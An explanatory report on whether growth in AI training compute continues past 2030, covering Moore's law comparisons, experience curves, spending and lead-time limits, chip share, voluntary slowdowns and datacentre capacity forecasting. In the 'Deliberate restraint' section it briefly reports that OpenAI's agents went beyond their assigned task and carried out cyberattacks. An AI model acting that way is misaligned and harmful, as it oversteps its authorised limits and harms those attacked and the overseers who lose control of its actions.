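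A longer-term version of the argument does not depend on transistors. steve.blog's *Moores law over 125 years* (2023) reproduces a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil of computing power per dollar. The chart covers 120 years and five changes of technology, beginning long before the integrated circuit, and shows the rate of improvement rising. The blog argues that customers want computation, so the end of one technology matters little if another replaces it.

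Money explains much of this persistence. As The Economist describes it, smaller transistors made better chips, better chips found more buyers, and the sales paid for research into still smaller transistors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says Moore's article also became a goal that the whole industry worked towards for fifty years. People who expect AI scaling to continue for decades think AI has both the sales and the shared goal, since sales are growing fast and every laboratory plans for the next increase in scale.

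The 38 to 0 record is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the predictions were about one trend in one industry and are far from 38 independent tests. Other trends in the same industry did end, so a forecast of their end would have been correct. According to The Economist, smaller transistors stopped becoming more energy-efficient, and the operating speed of high-end chips has barely risen since the mid-2000s.

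Moore's law also survived partly because people adjusted it. The doubling time had already lengthened to 17 months by 1975, according to an article for the Electrochemical Society. The chip that met Moore's forecast of 65,000 components used an unusual kind of memory, and the largest memory in general use had fewer than half as many components. Moore did not expect the trend to last for ever, but according to eWeek he told engineers in 2003 that their job was to "delay forever".

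### A forecast checked four years later

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, applied this reasoning to AI in a late 2021 essay. Veedrac argued that physics leaves room for far denser chips, and that companies had the money and the motive to build much larger systems even if chips stopped getting denser. Veedrac compared these claims with what had happened since in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

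The forecast about spending and system size held up best, as companies spent far more and connected many more chips. AI chips also improved so quickly that Veedrac could no longer tell how much of the gain came from smaller transistors. Part of the gain came from designers devoting more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses, a change they cannot repeat indefinitely.

The forecasts about components were less accurate. Veedrac underestimated how hard it would be to shrink SRAM, the fast memory that chipmakers build from transistors on the processor. When the manufacturer TSMC introduced its 3-nanometre generation in 2023, the SRAM cells in one version were the same size as in the previous generation. TSMC and Intel claim that their next generations will fit less than 20% more SRAM into the same area.

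Veedrac had also expected one of many experimental memory technologies to replace DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, whose progress had slowed. Most of those technologies have since "gone quiet". Veedrac now thinks that new nanotechnologies fail more often than the essay had assumed, and that having ten candidate solutions to a problem helps less than it seems to. Ordinary DRAM improved more than Veedrac had predicted, and manufacturers now plan to build it in three dimensions.

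The industry's own roadmap slipped too. The 2021 edition scheduled wiring with an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the distance from one parallel wire to the next) for 2028, but four years later the date had moved to 2033. According to the roadmap, part of the delay is due to better ways of combining chips, which reduce the need for finer wires. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay shows that progress is levelling off or that easier improvements are available.

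Both readings fit the premise that engineers find substitutes, but the substitutes that succeeded in this period were mostly improvements to existing methods, along with larger budgets. That is good evidence that scaling can continue for the next few years, while those methods can still be improved. For it to continue for decades, some of the experimental technologies would have to work.

### Experience curves

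In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time total output doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products and call it Wright's law, or the experience curve. If the first unit costs C and the manufacturer has made Q units, the next one costs C × Q⁻ᵇ, where b measures how fast the manufacturer learns. When b is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%.

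Moore's law can be read as a case of Wright's law. Total output of transistors grew exponentially, so their cost fell exponentially too. For AI, this suggests that expanding compute itself makes further expansion affordable.

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which is 1.58 doublings, and hardware price-performance has been improving 1.49-fold a year, which cuts the cost of a unit of computing by a third each year. Together these imply that the cost falls by roughly 22% with each doubling of the stock. This is only an illustration, because AI chips benefit from experience with every other kind of chip, and because falling costs also cause people to buy more chips.

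The formula gives rapid cost declines only if output keeps growing. When the stock triples in a year, it equals about one and a half years of production at the current rate. If production then stayed level, the next four doublings of total output would take 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 years. Over those 22-plus years, the cost would fall by 63%, which takes two and a half years at today's pace. Costs would fall somewhat faster with a level budget than with level production, because the same money would buy more chips each year as they got cheaper.

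Wright's law therefore cannot support decades of fast growth by itself, because something else has to keep output rising. The case for slower growth is easier to defend. Once AI has taken as large a share of the world's chip production as it can, AI chip production could keep growing with the chip industry, which has expanded for decades at a much slower rate.

### AI that pays for its own expansion

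If the last premise is right and AI can do a large share of the world's work, AI could supply the missing growth. It would raise output, and companies could spend part of the increase on more compute, which would let AI do more work.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the first step with a model that divides the economy into tasks. About 34% of American work tasks can be done remotely, and Epoch AI treats these as the tasks AI could affect. If AI doubled output in a tenth of them, GDP would rise by 1–2%. If it doubled output in half of them, GDP would rise by 6–10%.

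GDP rises by less than the share of tasks affected because tasks depend on one another. A software company that doubles its programming but not its sales effort will not double its revenue. As AI lowers the cost of some tasks, the tasks it cannot do come to limit total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Epoch AI's model accounts for it.

A 6–10% rise in US GDP is about $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year, which could easily justify a $200 billion cluster. But the rise happens only once, because after AI has doubled output in those tasks, there is no reason for the economy to grow faster unless AI takes over more of the remaining work. The gains may also arrive late. Epoch AI notes that American investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999, and online sales took about a decade to match it.

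Epoch AI also cites a simplified model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, in which a large enough training run can automate every task and the optimal level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world GDP. That result follows from the assumption of full automation. The loop weakens if AI remains unable to do some essential work, or if robots that do physical work spread slowly.

### Until 2030, or for decades

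The evidence up to 2030 cannot simply be extended, because at Epoch AI's growth rates a single training run would need every AI chip in the world by some point between 2030 and 2032. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while they were running. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow four- to five-fold a year and the stock of chips 2.3-fold, with runs not getting much longer. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as its 8-bit capacity did in the past year, the date moves to between 2031 and 2034.

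Spending also has a limit. A $200 billion cluster would cost a little under 1% of American GDP. Epoch AI finds that the hardware cost of leading clusters has risen 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate a single cluster would cost as much as today's entire American GDP by 2037 or 2038.

Better chips could provide some of the growth in compute. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement. Chips that improve 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year would reach that level in 10 to 15 years, although the true limit may be higher.

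| Premise | Support for growth until 2030 | Support for growth for decades |
|---|---|---|
| Compute has grown exponentially since 2010 | Strong, with spending plans to match until 2028 | Weak, because the largest runs approach the world's whole supply of chips |
| Several trends multiply | Strong | Weak, because run length and budgets have ceilings |
| Engineers replace exhausted techniques | Strong, and mostly with existing methods | Moderate for cheaper computing, none for larger budgets |
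| Costs fall with total output | Moderate | Only while output keeps growing |
| AI enlarges the economy | Helpful, though investors can pay in advance | Essential, and so far unproven |

Fast growth in AI compute for decades therefore depends mainly on AI taking over enough work to speed up economic growth. Someone who doubts that can still accept the case for scaling until 2030.

### A falling price and a rising bill

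The comparison with Moore's law has a serious weakness, because Moore's law lowered the price of each transistor while AI scaling has raised total spending. A transistor cost $1 in 1968, and by about 2003 a dollar bought 50 million of them, according to *Extending Moore's Law*, a US government web page.

Epoch AI reports in *AI in 2030* that the cost of training leading models rose 2.5-fold a year while chip performance per dollar rose 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the combined growth. Epoch AI's newer figures of 3.5-fold and 1.49-fold give almost the same share. Most of the growth in compute would therefore stop if budgets stopped growing.

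Defenders of the comparison reply that Moore's law required rising spending too. By 2003 the semiconductor industry had grown from nothing to more than $200 billion in annual revenue. *No exponential is forever* (Moore, 2003) attributed this growth to "a unique technology and an extremely elastic market". In an elastic market, a fall in price increases purchases so much that total spending rises. The extra revenue paid for the research and factories behind the next generation of chips.

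They can also say that AI has its own falling unit price. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls tenfold a year or faster. On this view, the AI equivalent of a transistor is a piece of useful work, and bills are growing because cheaper work attracts many more customers.

The reply shows that spending can rise for decades when a product keeps getting cheaper, but not that it can rise at AI's current pace. Even if the chip industry had started with sales of $1 million, it would have needed to grow only 28% a year to reach $200 billion in fifty years. At that rate, spending takes more than nine years to grow ten-fold. The cost of training leading models is growing 2.5-fold a year, so it grows ten-fold in two and a half years.

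Chipmakers also had customers for each generation before they paid for the next, whereas AI developers are borrowing and raising money well ahead of their revenue. If growth in AI spending settled at the chip industry's 28% a year and hardware performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year. That is faster than Moore's law but far slower than the five-fold annual growth of recent years.

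## The case that growth slows within a few years

People who predict a slowdown mostly expect compute to keep growing at a lower rate, such as 1.9-fold a year, which would still double it every thirteen months. They give four main reasons: the cost of a training cluster cannot keep multiplying, large projects take longer to finish than small ones, the leading laboratories will run out of chips that other companies now use, and developers may decide to go slower. Each reason applies to a different quantity, so one can be right while another is wrong.

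| Reason | What slows | When | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on spending | computing power of the cluster that trains one model | around 2029 | 1.4- to 1.55-fold a year |
| Longer lead times | a laboratory's installed compute, in dollars | gradually, from 2025 | about 1.5-fold a year on average until 2035 |
| Limited headroom | compute that the leading laboratories use | around 2030 | no faster than the world's installed compute |
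| Deliberate restraint | training and release of the most capable models | from 2026 | depends on developers and governments |

### The cost of one training cluster

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, made the argument about spending. He compared, at two-year intervals, the clusters that train leading models.

| Year | Chips | Computing power (FLOP per second) | Cost |
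|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 of the GB200 generation | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Computing power rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. This is close to Epoch AI's trend for training compute, which grows five-fold a year, or 3.6-fold excluding the effect of longer training runs. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of a cluster rises about 2.35-fold a year, and the rest of the growth in computing power comes from hardware price-performance, which improves roughly 1.4-fold a year.

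Nesov considers a $140 billion cluster in 2028 borderline plausible. Two years later the trend would require a $770 billion cluster, which he thinks no company could pay for unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, budgets stop multiplying around 2029, and compute then grows only through improvements in price-performance.

Growth of 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028 is a total increase of 3.55⁶, or about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years, which ends around 2050, his date.

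Nesov later brought the date forward to about 2045, because large companies grow richer even without a boom. The largest projects of the dot-com years cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and a big cloud company now spends three or four times as much in one year. If budgets triple again by 2050 and one cluster can absorb two years' worth, it would cost about $840 billion. Six times the budget brings the date forward by roughly five years. The implied growth rate is about 1.55-fold a year, though Nesov expects uneven growth, with bankruptcies in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

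Another objection is that competition could remove Nvidia's profit margins, so that the same money would buy more chips. Nesov replies that margins are at most about 60% of a cluster's cost, so removing them would give at most about 2.5 times the compute, which is less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year. If margins fall before 2029, the extra growth will come early and the slowdown afterwards will look sharper.

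Nesov's 2025 forecast for 2026 has held up reasonably well. Stargate Abilene, the site he used for that year, now has the computing power of about 400,000 GB200 chips. But models released this year probably trained on smaller clusters. Nesov later estimated that the largest used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a third of what a training run on all of Abilene could reach.

Those later estimates rise about four-fold a year to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2029 model, then about 1.7-fold a year to 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a 2031 model. A commenter in the discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* similarly expected fast growth to end between 2029 and 2031, when each company would be spending about $100 billion a year on compute, half of it for inference.

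Nesov forecasts 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030, the same figure as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. The two forecasts hardly differ before 2030, so the dispute is about what happens afterwards.

Judging by the sites under construction, the slowdown could begin a little early. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site planned for 2028, would cost about $86 billion, well short of $140 billion. However, a company could link several sites for one training run.

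Nesov compares two possible markets for AI. A product that is mildly useful to everyone earns about $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies do, which can't support a $770 billion cluster. A product that does a large share of the world's jobs competes for tens of trillions of dollars in wages, which would make the cluster affordable. The best reply to Nesov is that AI may become the second kind of product. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

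### The supply of text

Nesov also expects the second 2,000-fold increase to improve models less than the first, because developers will run short of human-written text.

Training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. (Parameters are the numerical settings that training adjusts, and many large models use only a fraction of them for any one token.) From published experiments, Nesov estimates that a model which uses about one parameter in 32 gets the best result for its compute with 240 tokens of text per active parameter. The text it needs then grows with the square root of training compute:

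tokens = √(40 × FLOP)

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens. A $140 billion cluster could perform a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which needs 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In one set of experiments, repeating a dataset up to five times was almost as good as having the same amount of new text, and up to fifteen repetitions still helped somewhat. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to use them fourteen times to reach 1,400 trillion. A further 2,000-fold rise in compute would increase the number of tokens needed another 45-fold.

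A shortage of text makes compute less valuable, but developers can still use it. They can choose model designs that use more of their parameters at once and need less text per parameter, though these designs are somewhat less efficient. They can also train on video or on text written by models, as Epoch AI expects. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that need less text while it was plentiful, so they may still find some.

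In 2025 Nesov was unsure whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, could teach new abilities or only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That doubt is harder to hold now that the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase has reported, in *AI #196* (November 2026), that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The model can't have copied the proof from existing text, although the result doesn't show which part of its training mattered most.

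### Longer lead times

Nesov argues that budgets will limit growth. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even while investors remained willing to pay, because they have to wait longer to learn whether each investment worked.

Nobody knows in advance what a thousand-fold increase in compute will earn, and a mistake on that scale would be extremely expensive. Investors therefore prefer to expand in steps, perhaps ten-fold each, and look at the revenue before they pay for the next one. They can't judge a step until the company has built the hardware, trained a model and sold it. Larger steps run into slower kinds of work:

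| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a datacentre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large datacentre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

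From these figures Epoch AI estimates that each ten-fold increase in a laboratory's compute lengthens lead times by about a year. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars, 67 times as much, in 5.3 years, or late 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035.

The delay is five years, even though compute has to grow less than a hundredfold, because growth slows throughout. As a simplified calculation, suppose the lead time starts at one year, lengthens by a year with each ten-fold rise in compute, and slows growth in proportion. A ten-fold rise at 2.2-fold a year takes 2.9 years, so *n* ten-fold rises take 2.9 × (*n* + *n*²/2) years. For a trillion dollars, *n* is 1.82, which gives just over ten years.

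The result depends heavily on the starting lead time. If it is already two years, as the table suggests for a $15 billion investment, the same calculation gives early 2033. Epoch AI also accepts that the effect on lead times might be half its central estimate, which again gives early 2033 if the starting lead time is one year.

Companies can also shorten lead times. xAI opened its Colossus 1 datacentre in 122 days, when it would normally have taken one or two years. Owners can apply for permits before they have funding, and they can open a large campus one building at a time. Construction times vary a lot between sites. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after starting construction, while Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana was on course to take four or five years.

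Spending since 2025 has not followed the forecast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is well above the 2.2-fold growth rate, which Epoch AI expected to decline. The most likely explanation is that investors didn't wait for returns on existing capacity before funding more. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, long before anyone could know what its existing capacity would earn. Ordering early removes that delay, but it increases the loss if demand is lower than expected.

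Growth may still slow somewhat. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from three-fold.

Lead times affect a laboratory's installed compute before they affect its training runs, because the laboratory can give training a larger share of the compute it has. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing five-fold a year for another one or two years, until 2026 or 2027.

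### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

A laboratory can grow faster than the chip industry only by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI examined how much larger that share could get, using estimates for the five developers with the most compute.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Share of the world's operating AI compute |
|---|---|---|
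| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | at least 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4–6% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory | uncertain | about 15% together |

The ranges for individual companies reflect uncertainty about how many of the world's chips were running at the time. The figures for Google and Meta are less precise because both also use their chips for advertising and video recommendations, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Much of the remaining compute runs smaller companies' language models, or models for images, biology and robotics.

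OpenAI's computing power grew partly because its share of the world's AI chips rose, from about 6% of all those sold by the end of 2024 to 8.5% a year later. Over that year its computing power rose a little over four-fold, as the world's stock grew three-fold and OpenAI's share of it grew 1.4-fold.

Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share would rise by a third each year, reaching 84% after five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

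The two laboratories can't get 100% of AI chips, because Google and Meta won't give up the ones that run their own businesses and other customers hold long-term contracts. If the laboratories' share could never exceed 60%, they would reach that limit in less than four years.

Their share at the end of 2026 is uncertain. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW for each company. If the world has about 35 GW of IT power in operation, the two would have around 30% of it, up from 15–20% a year earlier. Nesov estimates only 3–4 GW each, excluding the chips that cloud companies use to run the laboratories' models for their own customers, which would mean the share has barely changed. If the higher estimate is right, the two companies are using up their headroom much faster than Epoch AI projected.

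A laboratory can expand by taking over another's computing capacity. When Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents without adding any to the world total. This kind of growth is becoming more expensive, since the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Strong demand from the laboratories could also postpone the limit by making the whole industry grow faster, but Epoch AI doubts that it could do so by much. For the laboratories to keep growing their compute four-fold a year without taking a larger share of the industry's compute, the world's AI capex, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

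Reaching the limit would at first only slow the laboratories' growth from four-fold a year to the world's rate, which has recently been about 2.6-fold a year. Even if spending on new chips then stopped rising, the world's installed compute would grow 1.9-fold in the first year and about seven-fold over four years, assuming that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and no chips wear out. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies could go on training new models with better chips and better methods.

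### Deliberate restraint

Rapid growth in AI revenue would ease the limits from budgets, lead times and headroom by paying for larger clusters, earlier orders and more factories, but it would not remove a limit that developers set for themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down.

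Amodei's proposal concerns what models can do, and companies could follow it without buying fewer chips. If a two-year delay did apply to compute, four years of growth at five-fold a year would be spread over six years, which comes to 2.9-fold a year. OpenAI has suggested tracking the pace by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which does not directly measure hardware. Amodei's plan does restrict hardware for China, by limiting sales of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them.

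Both companies have since held back some of their work. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day", 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September to work on safety, and that OpenAI says this significantly hurt its competitive position. On 30 November Anthropic said it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began.

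Six weeks is a long delay when, by Amodei's account, competing American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it has little effect on the compute trend. At five-fold growth a year, training compute rises about 20% in six weeks, and a single delay postpones growth without lowering its later rate. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, and that smaller-scale research has continued in the meantime.

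The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that it postponed something. Anthropic still released products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Competitors also kept releasing models that month, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2.

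None of this appears to have reduced construction. Anthropic's compute spending rose from a reported $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, and the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Epoch AI's estimate of the power of Colossus 2 rose by about a third between early November and early December. A laboratory that postpones a training run generally still has to pay for the chips it has rented, so it has a strong incentive to use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

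It is too early to see much effect on construction, though, because the datacentres opening now result from decisions companies made in 2024 and 2025. If restraint in 2026 led companies to order less, less capacity would open around 2028.

Stronger limits would probably require governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can build their own successors. Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and according to Tech Trenches it wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would restrict one use of a model but would not limit the number of chips a company could run it on.

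Political support for a slowdown is uncertain. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, and Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The White House later supported placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, however, under a voluntary agreement. Amodei himself considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

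Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this is far too little. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. A very large datacentre takes two or three years to build, so a slowdown of many years would give owners time to cancel projects, though they would still want chips to run existing models.

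## How forecasts of datacentre capacity are made

Whether growth in compute slows around 2030 depends partly on how many gigawatts of datacentres open by then. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 118 to 183 GW for American capacity in 2030, and from 200 to 290 GW for the world's. Some of the spread comes from counting different kinds of power or site, and the rest from differences in method. Forecasters work from announced projects, requests to electricity utilities, chip shipments, expected demand or spending, or the trend in the size of training runs.

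### Adding up announced projects

Forecasters who use this method keep a list of sites, which they update from company announcements, planning applications and local news. They then take three steps:

1. Sort the sites by stage, such as operating, under construction, in advanced planning or in early planning.
2. Assume what share of each stage the owners will finish by the target year.
3. Add up what remains, and convert it into electricity use if needed.

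The result depends mostly on the share of capacity at each stage of development that is assumed to be finished. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from EPRI, an American research institute funded by electric utilities, lists the shares it assumes. In its low scenario, owners finish most of the capacity under construction and 25% of the capacity in advanced planning by 2030, and datacentres then use 9% of American electricity, up from 4–5% today. In the medium scenario, owners finish everything under construction, 75% of advanced planning and 10% of early planning, and datacentres use 13%. In the high scenario, datacentres use 17%.

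Suppose a region has 10 GW under construction, 20 GW in advanced planning and 40 GW in early planning. EPRI's medium shares give 10 + 15 + 4 = 29 GW. Its low shares, taking "most" as 90%, give 9 + 5 = 14 GW. Taking 15% off the whole list would give about 60 GW. The consulting firm McKinsey takes 15% off announced American projects, and 25% in Northern Virginia, to allow for those unlikely to go ahead. Its list may already leave out the most speculative plans, which would make a small discount reasonable.

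A stricter version counts only sites where construction is visible. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the IEA estimates that their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and will reach about 50 GW when complete. The 17 GW is roughly in line with Epoch AI's 20.4 GW for the 99 sites it covers. The 50 GW excludes projects that have not broken ground, so it is cautious for the next few years and far too low for the 2030s.

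Project lists tend to underestimate capacity in distant years, because nobody has announced most of the projects that will open then. For near years, they tend to give opening dates that are too early. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five datacentres to reach a gigawatt in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates in early December, only Colossus 2, New Carlisle and probably Stargate Abilene had done so, even counting facility power.

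Announced capacity also overstates demand. EPRI (2026) advises planners to treat it as a sign of what is in the pipeline, not a forecast of peak demand, because sites fill up gradually and some generate their own power or can cut their use on request.

### Adding up requests to utilities

Utilities and grid operators often start their forecasts from the applications they receive for new connections. An application costs little compared with a datacentre, so a developer may apply in several places and build wherever power is available first. A company that wants one 500 MW campus and applies to four utilities adds 2 GW to the total capacity requested.

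Much of this demand can be speculative. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by Bloomberg's energy research group BloombergNEF, reports that requests to Ohio Power fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money.

*Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, describes how the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the consultancy DNV corrected for the same problem. They had a commercial database with 407 sites in ERCOT's region and a log of 244 connection requests. They checked about 40 entries from each against permits, satellite images, news reports and interviews with developers, to judge whether and when each site would open. They then extended the findings to the rest of the database, but not to the rest of the log, because they concluded that the requests they had checked already included most of the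 viable projects.

| Installed capacity in ERCOT's region (GW) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High case | 10.2 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 45.8 |
| Base case | 10.2 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 44.8 |
| Low case | 10.2 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 44.8 |

The cases differ mainly in timing. The high case brings sites forward by a year where possible, and the low case delays them by one or two years and allows for some of them failing. They converge by 2030 only because the table leaves out projects that developers proposed after 2025.

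The base case seems to expect new capacity too early. It has Texas adding 21 GW in 2027, whereas BloombergNEF estimates that the whole American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new datacentre demand in one year. A site's demand is well below its capacity, but even if demand were half of capacity, Texas alone would match the national record.

Rosenberg and colleagues also used meter readings from 54 Texas datacentres to study how much power sites draw. After about two years, a site's highest demand levelled off at 40–50% of its approved connection. Its typical daily peak was about 20% of the connection for the first 1,000 days and rose slowly to 30%. Their base case for 2035 therefore has 48 GW of installed capacity but only 14 GW of demand when the grid is busiest. Annual electricity use is 107 TWh, an average of 12 GW.

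These ratios may be too low for the sites companies are building now. Only six of the 54 datacentres were large AI sites, and Epoch AI finds that AI datacentres draw 60–80% of their facility power on average. A planner who applied the Texas ratios to a gigawatt AI campus could underestimate its demand by half or more.

In April 2025, ERCOT forecast that datacentre demand would rise from 8.2 GW in 2025 to 37.9 GW in 2030. It had measured the fraction of requested power that projects from 2022 to 2024 went on to use, and applied that fraction to every later request, including many it could not link to an identifiable project. Rosenberg and colleagues' figures are similar until 2027 and then rise far more slowly. But for those later years they shared out the national growth forecast by other organisations, including BloombergNEF, whose forecast has since risen sharply.

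### Counting chips

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from the equipment. For each type of server, the calculation is:

electricity use = servers in operation × rated power × utilisation × average PUE × hours

Forecasters estimate the number of servers in operation by adding up past and expected shipments and subtracting servers that have reached the end of their lives. For example, a million of Nvidia's GB200 chips need 2.1 GW of IT power, including servers and networks, and about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.3. If the site averages 70% of that facility power, it draws 1.9 GW and uses about 17 TWh a year.

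The IEA applies the same approach to the whole world, according to *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026), a comparison of the main American forecasts. The weak point is the number of chips, because shipments more than a year or two ahead must also be forecast, and a small error in their growth rate compounds. The IEA's 2025 report forecast that American datacentres would use 426 TWh in 2030, while Smith and colleagues' main forecast a year later was 649 TWh. Much of the difference probably comes from another year of chip sales.

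The IEA's 2025 assumption about growth in AI servers' electricity use already looks low. The base case in its *Energy demand from AI* has that use growing 30% a year to 2030. Gartner estimates that it grew 84% in 2025 and is growing 84% again in 2026, from 95 to 175 TWh. If the IEA's rate runs from 2024, electricity use would rise 4.8-fold by 2030. Gartner's figures imply a 3.4-fold rise by 2026, so growth would have to slow to 9% a year after that to match the IEA's base case.

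The method can also overestimate capacity, because it assumes that every chip shipped is installed in a building with power. A forecaster can't tell from shipments alone how many chips are still in storage.

### BloombergNEF's two forecasts

BloombergNEF bases its forecasts on a list of projects, and in July 2026 it added a scenario based on chips. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the United States will have 118 GW of installed datacentre capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. These figures are 52% and 83% higher than BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecasts, which were therefore about 78 and 106 GW.

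BloombergNEF's forecast rose mainly because developers announced another 101 GW of American projects in the meantime. If those projects explain the whole increase, BloombergNEF expects about 40 GW of them to open by 2030 and a total of 88 GW by 2035. Much of the capacity would open after 2030 because most of it belongs to companies other than hyperscalers. These companies take 8.4 years to develop a site, compared with 5.3 years for hyperscalers, and nearly all of the difference comes before construction starts.

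Expecting 88 of 101 GW is generous, because BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest American projects, totalling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a datacentre. Experienced developers are also attempting much larger projects than before. In early 2015 the median large project was 2.1 times the size of its developer's largest completed project, and by late 2025 it was 8.7 times. BloombergNEF says this makes the projects riskier but may not lead to cancellations.

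BloombergNEF forecasts that hyperscalers' own capacity will triple to 57 GW by 2035 and everyone else's will nearly quintuple to 138 GW. Working backwards, the country had about 48 GW in 2025 and would add about 14 GW a year until 2030, then 15 GW a year until 2035. It added 13 GW in the year to July 2025, according to the database that Rosenberg and colleagues used, so BloombergNEF expects construction to speed up only slightly.

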